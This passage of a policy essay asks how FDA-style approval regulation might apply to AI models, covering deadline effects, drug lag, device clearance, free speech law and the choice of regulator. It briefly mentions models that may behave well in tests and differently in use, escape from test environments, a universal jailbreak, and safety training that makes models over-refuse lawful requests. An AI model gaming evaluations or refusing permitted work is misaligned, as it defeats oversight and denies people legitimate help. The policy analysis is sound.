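In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The finding suggested that user fees had sped up approval with some loss of safety.

Carpenter and colleagues extended the work in 2012, first by examining the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, that chance had fallen almost twelvefold from its peak. Before the deadlines, there was no such peak in the sixth month.

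They gave a plausible reason for the pattern. Missing too many deadlines could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff, while a poor decision might not be discovered for years. Once a drug had missed its deadline, it no longer counted towards the annual target, so the agency had less reason to hurry.

Among 337 drugs submitted after the deadlines began, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. Evidence from advisory committees suggested that work on labels and risk management suffered in the final weeks.

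Staff economists at the FDA disagreed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said the 2012 data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious explanations. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems.

The central difficulty is that a drug with a worrying side effect prompts more questions and takes longer to review. Its approval is therefore more likely to fall near the deadline, and it would be more likely to have trouble later even without a rush. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by comparing deadline approvals with drugs approved at similar points before deadlines existed, and got similar results. Withdrawals are so rare that a few disputed cases can still change the estimate substantially.

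Downing and colleagues later found support for some effect. Products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05), though some of these drugs were also in the earlier studies. A fast review was not itself a bad sign. Products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the safety event rate of others, perhaps because easier applications were reviewed faster.

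*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found a similar pattern where no law sets a deadline. Approvals around the world surge in December, at month-ends and before major national holidays, and the drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. December accounts for about 20% of approvals, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). Rushed decisions are a likely part of the explanation, since there is no obvious reason why more dangerous drugs would be ready just before Christmas.

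There is strong evidence that deadlines cause drug approvals to bunch together, but the evidence that this harms patients is suggestive and disputed. Designers of an AI approval gate should take the risk seriously because frontier developers have more reason than drug companies to press for a decision within weeks.

If the FDA misses a review deadline, the drug still cannot be sold. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposed framework for frontier AI in which CAISI, the federal evaluator, would have to test each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could launch anyway. Under that rule, a short-staffed evaluator would let models through without finishing its tests, much as the FDA could have let thalidomide through under the 1938 law.

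The FDA has been trying much shorter reviews. In October 2025 it announced the first nine recipients of vouchers promising a decision in one to two months. Representative Jake Auchincloss complained to the FDA commissioner that the selection was not transparent. Public Citizen's *Comments to the FDA about the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* called the timelines dangerously short. It also objected that Congress had not authorised the scheme, that some criteria had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness, and that political appointees were inappropriately involved. Even a mature approval system can start to resemble the informal AI reviews of 2026 if officials choose who is reviewed first.

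### What refusal and delay cost patients

A patient who dies because a useful drug arrived late or not at all does not appear in any count of safety events. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure that loss, and his work began a long argument about what became known as the "drug lag".

American companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, used the earlier years to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 amendments, and blamed the law for the shortfall. He then compared his estimate of what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients with the money that the law saved people from spending on drugs that did not work.

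He found that the lost benefits greatly exceeded the savings, and that the net effect was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, he also concluded that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the share of ineffective drugs.

Policymakers received such studies coldly, but other researchers raised substantive objections. The law was probably not the only cause of the decline. Economists who compared the United States with Britain found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, though the American fall was steeper. This supports Peltzman's claim that the amendments did damage, but it reduces how much of the decline can be attributed to them.

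His way of valuing drugs also assumed that doctors and patients could judge fairly well from experience which ones worked, but often they could not. The 1962 law made the FDA re-examine drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had reached final decisions on 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, about 31%, ineffective, including some that doctors had been prescribing for decades. Congress required proof for old drugs as well as new ones, unlike the EU's AI Act, which exempts many high-risk systems already on sale.

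In his figures, Peltzman gave little weight to the knowledge that the law produced. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whom the AI Now Institute cites, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. A new drug is worth more to a patient if it has been through a good trial, because the doctor then knows when to use it.

The delay in review has since largely disappeared. In recent years the FDA has approved most new drugs before any other country's regulator, which suggests that slow administration caused much of the old lag. However, Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of approval regulation is the experiments done before approval, and faster reviewers cannot remove that cost. A company may still abandon a drug that would have helped a small group of patients because the trials would cost more than the drug could earn.

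An AI gate would involve the same trade-off. Wrongful refusals may delay software that finds cancers or patches security holes, and the people who would have benefited will rarely know. A regulator should therefore publish its refusals and delays as well as any harm from the products it approved, so that outsiders can estimate both kinds of error.

### Whether a general-purpose model can go through the same process

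Carpenter and Ezell explain that in approval regulation, compulsory testing and the regulator's power to refuse a product strengthen each other. The regulator usually wants more proof than the company needs to convince itself, so the company tests more, and it follows the regulator's methods because its sales depend on doing so. Drug companies also earn the most from their newest products, so they have reason not to anger an agency that will judge the next one. Frontier AI developers release models often, so a regulator with a veto would probably have similar influence over them.

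The system works for drugs partly because of conditions that AI does not fully share.

| Condition | New drug | Software that ranks job applicants | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | One molecule at stated doses | One version for stated kinds of job | A model that others can modify and connect to new tools |
| Intended use | A named disease | Shortlisting | Almost anything done with text, images or a computer |
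| Main test | Randomised trial | Bias test, or a trial across workplaces | Many different tests, with no complete list of harms |
| Harm before release | Mostly to trial participants | Little | Theft, internal misuse or escape from a test environment |
| Others who can say no | Doctors and insurers | Employers | Business customers, to some extent |

Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients. But a customer can retrain an AI model or build it into a system that acts on its own, and either change may alter its risks. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product, and might learn little about one version from a report of harm caused by another.

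Drug reviewers also know where to look for many of the dangers. The liver breaks down many drugs, so toxicologists have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate how often a drug causes it. Carpenter and Ezell worry that regulators of frontier models may be able to name a harm without being able to estimate its probability, or may fail to imagine it at all. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, mostly covers dangers that the testers have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

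A molecule also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Training may teach an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in use, and a larger sample would not solve that problem.

Drug regulation does cope with one kind of open-ended use. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a disease the FDA never considered, although the company generally may not promote it for that disease. A trained professional still has to decide on the new use, and an insurer can refuse to pay for it. Most people who find a new use for a chatbot have nobody to check it in this way.

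Controls on a frontier model also need to begin before release, because a stolen model can be used immediately, whereas there is little risk that anyone will steal and use a failed drug. The FDA's control over human trials starts years before a drug is sold. A similar rule for AI could partly address the risk by requiring developers to get permission before training a very large model or using it widely inside the company. The SAFE AI draft's tests before internal use would come close to this.

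Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of frontier AI may not yet exist. They think the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk. There are only about five frontier labs, so a regulator can at least identify the main companies, and training their models requires large data centres that are hard to hide. Measuring risk is harder than enforcement, because a regulator cannot learn from inspections which results should count as too dangerous.

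Carpenter and Ezell do not treat these obstacles as permanent. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to act only after a drug was on sale, and it did not reach its modern form until 1962. European regulators once asked for less evidence but moved towards the American standard, contrary to the common fear that countries will compete by weakening their rules. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning from experience is dangerous if the first severe accident is hard to recover from.

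*Certified Safe* is more favourable to a gate but does not propose introducing one immediately. It separates urgent preparations from others that must be well under way before approval applies to frontier models. It also recommends regulation from training until after deployment, including "checkpoint capability estimation", which tests whether a partly trained model's abilities are growing as expected. A developer could then stop before finishing a model it could not handle safely. These checkpoints are somewhat like Phase I drug trials, because both are meant to find danger while exposure is still small.

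The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review fits best for applications with a particular use, because a regulator can then test whether they are safe and work. For the base models underneath them, it considers listing the possible harms potentially intractable and suggests looking to financial regulation and its treatment of systemic risk. It still wants developers to document base models and their training data, since nobody can properly evaluate a hiring product without knowing what it runs on. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) goes further, using the FDA's oversight of medical devices as a template for regulating the most capable base models too.

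AI Now also argues that a regulator cannot decide whether a risk is worth taking unless it knows what the product achieves, a point that much of the debate over AI safety leaves out. The makers of the ranking software would have to show both that it treats women fairly and that it chooses better workers. They could let a random half of 400 warehouses use it for a year and compare how many new employees stay in each half. If the software made no difference, even a small risk of discrimination would not be worth taking.

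The people who benefit from an AI system may also not be the ones it puts at risk. A patient usually takes a drug for her own good, but when an employer buys software to rank job applicants, the applicants bear the consequences of its mistakes. An approval gate based only on buyers' satisfaction would miss most of the harm.

AI Now also finds that a regulator's influence is greatest before a product goes on sale. Even for drugs, compliance weakens afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite research showing that, five years later, the makers of drugs approved in 2008 had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. An AI regulator should therefore try to obtain any essential information while it can still withhold approval.

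### AI products the FDA already authorises

Software that reads medical scans or flags a likely stroke can count as a medical device, and the FDA reviews most such products before sale. It had authorised more than 800 AI devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. An approval gate for AI is therefore already in routine use, although it is usually much easier to pass than the one for new drugs.

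Premarket approval, the most demanding route, covers the highest-risk devices and normally requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. A maker with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can use the "De Novo" route, in which the FDA decides what evidence and safeguards that kind of device needs. Most makers use the third route, 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Nearly all AI devices have reached the market this way, often without a new clinical trial.

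The De Novo route can produce a convincing test of AI. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. The company tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. The pass marks, set beforehand, were 85% and 82.5%. The test was convincing because the product had a single task, its answers could be checked independently, and it could fail to meet the required accuracy.

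Many AI devices are authorised with much less evidence. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 authorisations for a 2024 article in Nature Medicine and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. Some of the others may have had good evidence in confidential files, but a hospital deciding whether to buy one could not check it.

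In 2025 Lee and colleagues reported in JAMA Health Forum that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024, about 6%, had been recalled. There were 182 recalls in total, most often over diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% came within a year of authorisation. A device recall can mean a software correction that leaves the product in use, so these figures do not show that 6% of the devices were too dangerous to sell. The eventual number of recalls will probably be higher, because the newest devices had had little time to fail. But the number of early recalls suggests that better testing before sale would have caught some of the faults.

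Equivalence is attractive for AI because developers produce new versions so often, and the FDA already lets some device makers get certain future changes authorized in advance. But small differences can accumulate. Suppose a product detects 87% of cases, and reviewers treat a successor as equivalent if it detects no more than two percentage points fewer. If each new product is compared only with the one before it, the fifth successor could detect just 77%. An AI rule could prevent this by holding every version to a fixed pass mark. The FDA does something similar for software like IDx-DR, requiring each new entrant to supply its own clinical performance data even if it uses the equivalence route.

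## Who may refuse release, and under what rules

American law lets a public agency refuse to approve a new drug, and few people now dispute that power. People disagree about whether anyone should have similar power over AI models, and about who could be trusted with it.

### The case for a power to refuse

The usual alternative is to let a product go on sale and make the company pay for any harm. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that under this system a company takes too little care if it couldn't pay the full damages or if its victims are unlikely to sue. Women rejected by the ranking software rarely know they have a claim. A frontier model that helped someone start an epidemic could cause more damage than its developer is worth.

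Some harm also cannot be undone. Suppose delaying a model for two months costs its developer and users $2 billion, and the extra work would remove a flaw that could otherwise cause $500 billion of permanent damage. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of that damage exceeds 0.4%. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, but when the possible damage is this large, even a small risk can justify a short delay. If the developer can correct the model's mistakes and compensate the victims, the same calculation will often favour releasing the model and inspecting it afterwards.

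Governments have usually waited for an accident before regulating. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. They fear that a first disaster with very capable AI might leave no chance to learn from it.

The developer also knows far more about its model than anyone else. In Shavell's analysis this counts against a gate, because a poorly informed regulator will make poor decisions. But the power to refuse release gives the regulator more information, because a company that cannot sell until it has produced evidence will produce more of it, as with drugs. At present, companies grant outside testers access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*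 points out.

Outside evaluators can find flaws in a model without having the power to block its release. According to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past the safeguards) and published the result. The institute could not have made OpenAI fix the flaw before releasing the model.

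A refusal need not be final. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "release gate" at which a regulator that finds the independent tests unconvincing could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Most disputes would then be about what the developer has to do before release.

### Free speech

American courts are more suspicious of a rule that requires permission to speak, known as a prior restraint, than of a penalty imposed after a trial, because an official who refuses permission can keep the public from hearing the words at all. Whether an AI approval gate is a prior restraint depends partly on which part of a model counts as speech.

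Mark and Scher, who favour approval before release, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because weights instruct a machine and no human can read them as an argument. They also think it probably protects most outputs, because a person who writes a pamphlet with a chatbot is still speaking and other people have a right to read it. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these points.

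The closest precedent is a case about encryption. In the 1990s, export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing his encryption program's source code online. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas and that the rules gave officials too much discretion and placed too few limits on them. The court withdrew the opinion before it could become binding, but the case is still awkward for the government because the Commerce Department ran those rules too.

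Licensing can be lawful. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it agreed that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The board had no firm deadline. An exhibitor who disagreed with it had to go to court and show that his film was lawful, with no assurance of a quick ruling. The Court required a prompt decision, put the burden of proof on the censor and required prompt review by a judge. It reasoned that a censor may give less weight to free expression than a court would, because a censor's job is to censor.

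An AI gate can easily include a deadline and a court hearing. The burden of proof is harder to assign, because the drug model puts it on the company and *Freedman* puts it on the state. Later cases offer a way to avoid this conflict. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large events in a park, the Supreme Court held that a permit rule that applies regardless of what people say does not need the full *Freedman* procedure, but does need clear standards and effective court review.

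A test of whether a model can break into a power station's computers fits that description fairly well, since it measures what the model can do, but a test of whether the model criticises the president does not. A test of whether it gives instructions for making a biological weapon falls in between, because the instructions are text but the danger comes from their use. If a court decided that a test targeted the content of speech, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

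Mark and Scher think it could meet that standard for weapons. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training listed terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. They are less sure about the risk that humans lose control of an AI system, which some judges may find too abstract.

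Critics argue more convincingly that training a model to pass a gate could have side effects. Developers do not fully understand how training changes a model, and Mark and Scher cite research suggesting that safety training can worsen some political biases. A company could therefore pass a weapons test by making its model evasive about lawful subjects. To limit this, a gate could also cap how many lawful requests an approved model may refuse, as the Chinese standard does for its own purposes.

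In the safest design, the developer must supply the evidence and the regulator must decide by a deadline. If the regulator refuses release, it must justify the refusal to a judge who rules quickly. This design is slightly less strict than the drug model but much more likely to survive in court.

The speech objection is much weaker for the ranking software, because employers use its scores to make decisions about people. Mark and Scher cite a 2000 appeals court decision that upheld a registration requirement for the seller of software that told customers when to trade. A court could reasonably see a hiring score the same way.

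### What Congress would have to say

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" before it settles a question of great economic or political importance. Control over the release of frontier models is surely such a question, so an agency would need a statute that clearly authorizes it to refuse release. The statute would also have to be precise, because *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

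Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to run a general gate. The Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses CAISI, can write voluntary standards but cannot enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden's 2023 order relied on, exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence, so a president who used it to keep a product off the market would risk a lawsuit.

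According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic restricted access for foreign nationals everywhere, even though the rule it cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China. The letter also relied on a section of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

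The department's power over foreigners inside the United States depends on a "release" of technology to them. A customer who sends a prompt to Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect millions of answers and use them to train an imitation. According to the Harvard essay, this argument would probably fail because the same rules exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer it. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

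A statute could avoid this by naming the regulator, defining the covered models and listing the harms that justify refusal. It should expressly authorize the regulator to block both paid access and the publication of weights. Mark and Scher think Congress doesn't have to list every measure, as long as each one clearly falls within the power it grants.

Congress would also have to deal with how slow federal rulemaking is. A major rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in a second review. That is 240 days, not counting the time it takes to write the rule. Congress can exempt the regulator from some of these steps. It would be sensible to set the list of harms in the statute and let the regulator update the tests quickly, with each update lapsing unless the public gets a chance to comment on it within, say, six months.

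### Conditions that drift from safety to content

A regulator that controls a company's revenue can ask for things unrelated to safety. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, imagines an administration that first asks for safeguards against cyberweapons and later asks a developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy". He points to China, where algorithm registration grew into a licensing system with political conditions.

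The Chinese example supports only half of his argument. Registration did become approval, but the 2023 rules on generative AI already required services to uphold "core socialist values". Officials there had political aims from the start, so the case is better evidence of what the Chinese government wanted than of how approval gates develop in general.

American evidence is more troubling for supporters of a gate. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California ruled that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism, not because of a credible threat. The Center for American Progress notes that the Trump administration has already issued an order against "woke AI", and says it is easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to what models say as a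 condition of release.

In May, Loesel proposed as a remedy that testing stay voluntary and be run through CAISI. In June, OpenAI restricted a launch because the government asked it to. Officials therefore had leverage even without a licensing law, but the lack of one meant that no rule limited what they could ask for.

A statute can limit the regulator's conditions by giving a closed list of harms, forbidding conditions about political views, and voiding any condition the regulator has not published. A company would still hesitate to sue an agency that will judge its next product, so outside groups should be able to challenge a condition too. These safeguards would make abuse easier to prove, though they would not stop a government that ignores its courts.

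### Large developers, small developers and foreign models

An approval gate can protect established companies from smaller competitors. A review fee as large as the FDA's, about $4 million, would add 0.4% to a $1 billion training cost and 40% to a $10 million one.

Belfield proposes applying the gate only above a threshold of computing power. Laws and proposals have often used 10²⁶ operations, which only a few companies could afford when he wrote. He expected regulators to deal with the five to ten largest developers and to raise the threshold over time. The threshold is a practical starting point because a developer knows before training whether it will exceed it. However, computing power is only a proxy for danger, and Belfield accepts that his argument weakens if developers find much more efficient methods. A regulator therefore also needs a way to apply the gate to a model below the threshold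 that turns out to be dangerous.

The unpublished White House framework has created a different advantage for large firms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials previewed it to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Small developers benefit from the framework's exemption for lower-cost open models, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, but they cannot plan around the exemption without seeing its limits. Publishing the framework would remove much of the large firms' advantage and place little burden on the government.

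The British government has argued that if a country imports its models, a national gate may do no more than cut off its access to them. A developer in California can skip a modest market and sell everywhere else. British hospitals and companies would then lose a useful product, while the risks from its use elsewhere would remain. A hacker in another country could still use the model to attack a British bank.

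This is a good argument against a purely British gate for catastrophic risks, but it does not apply to every AI product. If Britain refused the ranking software, British employers could not use it on British applicants, so the refusal would protect those applicants as intended. An importing country can sensibly control local uses such as hiring, policing and medicine, while control over the most dangerous models works best where companies build them. Large markets also have more bargaining power, because few developers would give up all their customers in the EU.

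Importing countries could also act together. Belfield suggests an international agency that would certify national regimes, with access to advanced chips as the reward for taking part. In the meantime, a country like Britain may learn more by testing models early with developers' cooperation than by threatening a ban it would hesitate to use. But it should admit that relying on cooperation leaves the final decision to foreign companies and governments.

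### Four possible decision-makers

A public agency has the clearest claim to refuse a product, because it acts under a law that voters can change and courts can enforce. But Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the independence of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve by making them answerable to the White House. If he is right, the president could dismiss an AI regulator for refusing or approving a particular company's model.

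That is a real loss, but agencies have sources of independence besides removal protection. Presidents could always dismiss the head of the FDA, and the agency still built a reputation for judging drugs on the evidence. It had a detailed statute and thousands of career scientists, and courts could review its reasons. An AI agency would need all of these but would start with few of them. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the federal cybersecurity agency, one of the bodies meant to set up the new testing, had lost a third of its staff. State regulators are one alternative, since the ruling concerns the president's control of federal officials.

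An industry body under public supervision could hire experts faster. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers fund and that can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for frontier AI. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling in the United States. Days later, the administration was considering its own version, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

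FINRA oversees thousands of brokers, so no single firm can easily dominate it. An industry body for the few frontier labs would be as exposed to pressure as a regulator funded by their fees, and each lab would have a commercial interest in delaying the others. The Council on Foreign Relations compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 crisis. It recommends that industry money pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the safety standards. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace…*, would give industry bodies only a narrow role beside public regulators.

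If an industry body refused to approve a model's release, American law would probably require a public agency to confirm the refusal. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a broker, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not use that kind of power without government supervision. An industry body could add expertise, but the decision would still be subject to politics.

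Gadinis prefers an independent standards board with a corps of auditors, and uses accounting as his example. Accountants set up an international standards committee in 1973. In 2001 it became a separate board whose full-time members had left their firms, and in 2009 public regulators gained a veto over the board's appointments but not over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

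The design is attractive, especially the narrow veto, but the committee took 28 years to become independent. Accountants could also draw on centuries of bookkeeping, while there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a frontier model is. Auditors are good at checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, but whether a measured risk is acceptable to the public is a political judgement that a private auditor has no special right to make.

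The developer can act earliest, since it can stop a model halfway through training. Some developers have refused or limited releases. Gadinis reports that Microsoft's internal review has handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019 and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its most capable model to a small group of cybersecurity partners. These decisions matter because the companies gave up sales, but a company can reverse such a decision as freely as it made it. In 2023 OpenAI's board, which existed partly to restrain the company, dismissed its chief executive and had to take him back within days.

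The best arrangement would split the work among several parties. The developer would keep its power to stop a release, accredited auditors would check the evidence, and a standards board with no industry funding would write the tests. A public agency would make the final decision, subject to review by the courts. Splitting the work makes the process slower and more expensive, so it suits frontier models better than ranking software, for which one certifier and a clear numerical limit may be enough.

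### What affected people can add

None of the four decision-makers is likely to be harmed by a bad approval the way a rejected job applicant is. *Assembling Accountability*, a report by Emanuel Moss and colleagues (2021) for the research institute Data & Society, explains why this affects the assessment itself. Assessors choose what to measure as an "impact", which stands in for the harm that people experience. If they choose badly, a product can have a small measured impact and still do a lot of harm.

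Suppose the retrained ranking software shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 255 of 1,000 women, as before. Of the 1,000 women, 100 have just spent two years caring for children, and the software shortlists only five of them. That is 5%, compared with about 28% of the other women and 30% of the men. This gap is not visible in the overall ratio of 0.85. An assessor might never think to check for career breaks, but a group of mothers returning to work would probably suggest it at the first meeting.

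Moss and colleagues distinguish between letting the public read an assessment and consulting people while it is being written. Early consultation is more useful because it can change what the company measures. It also takes participants' time, so a regulator should pay them and report what it did with their suggestions. Otherwise, companies can consult people, change nothing and still describe the product as community-tested.

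Affected people should not normally vote on approval. Mothers returning to work, for example, know a great deal about career breaks, but they have no mandate to weigh their own interests against those of other applicants. It would be better to give affected people the right to propose harms for testing, submit evidence before the decision, and challenge an approval afterwards. The right to challenge matters because a refused company will appeal, but a bad approval stands if nobody else can contest it. If only companies can appeal, the regulator will learn to avoid refusals.

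A frontier model affects almost everyone, so the regulator would have to work through organisations such as unions, hospitals, consumer groups and civil liberties groups. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that people would distrust a body that tested only for the dangers that worry companies and security agencies and left out jobs, privacy and inequality. A release gate probably cannot settle all of these concerns. No test before launch can show how many jobs a model will eliminate, and a regulator who refused models over job losses would be making economic policy. The regulator should state which concerns it will not decide, so that legislators know they are still responsible for them.

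### A short test of legitimacy

Six conditions for a legitimate refusal recur in the replies to these objections: authority in law, published criteria, written reasons, a deadline, an appeal, and a decision-maker independent of both the company and its political enemies. These conditions can be applied to the American actions of 2026, China's filing regime, and the EU's outside certification of biometric systems.

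| Condition | US export letter to Anthropic | US request to OpenAI | China's filing regime | EU outside certification (from December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority in law | Claimed, but doubtful | No power to compel | Yes, though practice goes beyond "filing" | Yes |
| Published criteria | No | No | Yes, including political ones | Yes, though technical standards are late |
| Reasons | Private, and incomplete | None published | None published for refusals | Detailed reasons to the applicant |
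| Deadline | None for lifting the controls | None | None in the 2023 measures | None in the Act |
| Appeal | Very limited | Nothing formal to appeal | Weak, since courts answer to the party | Yes |
| Independence | No | No | No | Partly, since the provider pays |

The letter to Anthropic does worst on reasons and notice. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply, and that the letter did not mention the cybersecurity concern behind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publicly explain why it had singled out one company. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. That may well be true, but Anthropic's customers and rivals had no way to check.

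China does better than the United States at publishing its criteria, and a developer in Beijing knows the pass marks in advance. Publishing criteria does not by itself make them legitimate, because a government can publish a rule that restricts political speech, follow it consistently and still be censoring. The criteria must concern harms that the law may properly prevent, and a court that the government does not control must be able to enforce that limit.

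The EU's procedure meets most of the conditions, although it covers few products and leaves the timing to the company and its certifier. Certifiers also check biometric systems against written requirements, which is easier than deciding whether a new general-purpose model is too dangerous to release.

An emergency may justify postponing some of the conditions. If a regulator learns that criminals can use a new model to shut down hospitals, it should be able to stop access that day. The statute should require written reasons within a few days and a hearing soon afterwards, and the order should expire automatically after perhaps 30 days unless a judge extends it. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so such a rule would not necessarily have shortened them, but it would have made the department show a judge how serious the bypass was.

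## Deciding what evidence is enough for approval

A regulator with clear legal power to refuse a model still has to decide which test results justify refusing it. If the statute's only standard is "acceptable risk", two honest officials can read the same file and reach opposite conclusions. They will agree more often if the regulator has already specified the harm to be assessed, how much of it is tolerable, the test and the margin for error.

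### Four choices behind a yes or no

Tutt's rule for screening software specifies most of these choices in one sentence. It defines the harm as under-representation of a protected group and sets the tolerable level at 20% and the margin at 95% confidence. The regulator only has to add a test, such as running the software on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications.

For a frontier model, even deciding which harm to assess takes some work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, defines severe harm to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. Nobody can test for such an incident directly, so OpenAI tests for abilities that would make one more likely. For biological and chemical weapons, the second of the framework's three risk tiers covers a model that meaningfully helps someone with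 basic technical training make a known threat.

OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is a good choice because if testers compared each model with the previous year's chatbots, every new model could add a little help without any of them ever crossing the threshold.

The tolerable level of risk needs a probability as well as a size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers state both. Almost everyone would reject a one-in-ten chance of 50 deaths and accept a one-in-a-billion chance, but a rule that specifies only the number of deaths doesn't set a limit between the two.

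The margin for error determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It did this in August 2026 with a model called Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Within a month, further tests confirmed that Astra had these abilities.

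The regulator should make all four choices before it sees any results. Otherwise it may unintentionally set the threshold just below the score of a product it likes.

### Fixed limits, cost-benefit judgement and safety cases

A fixed limit is the easiest rule to apply fairly. The developer knows the target in advance, competitors face the same one, and a court can check the decision. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sets such limits for software that advises doctors. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for each measurement and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

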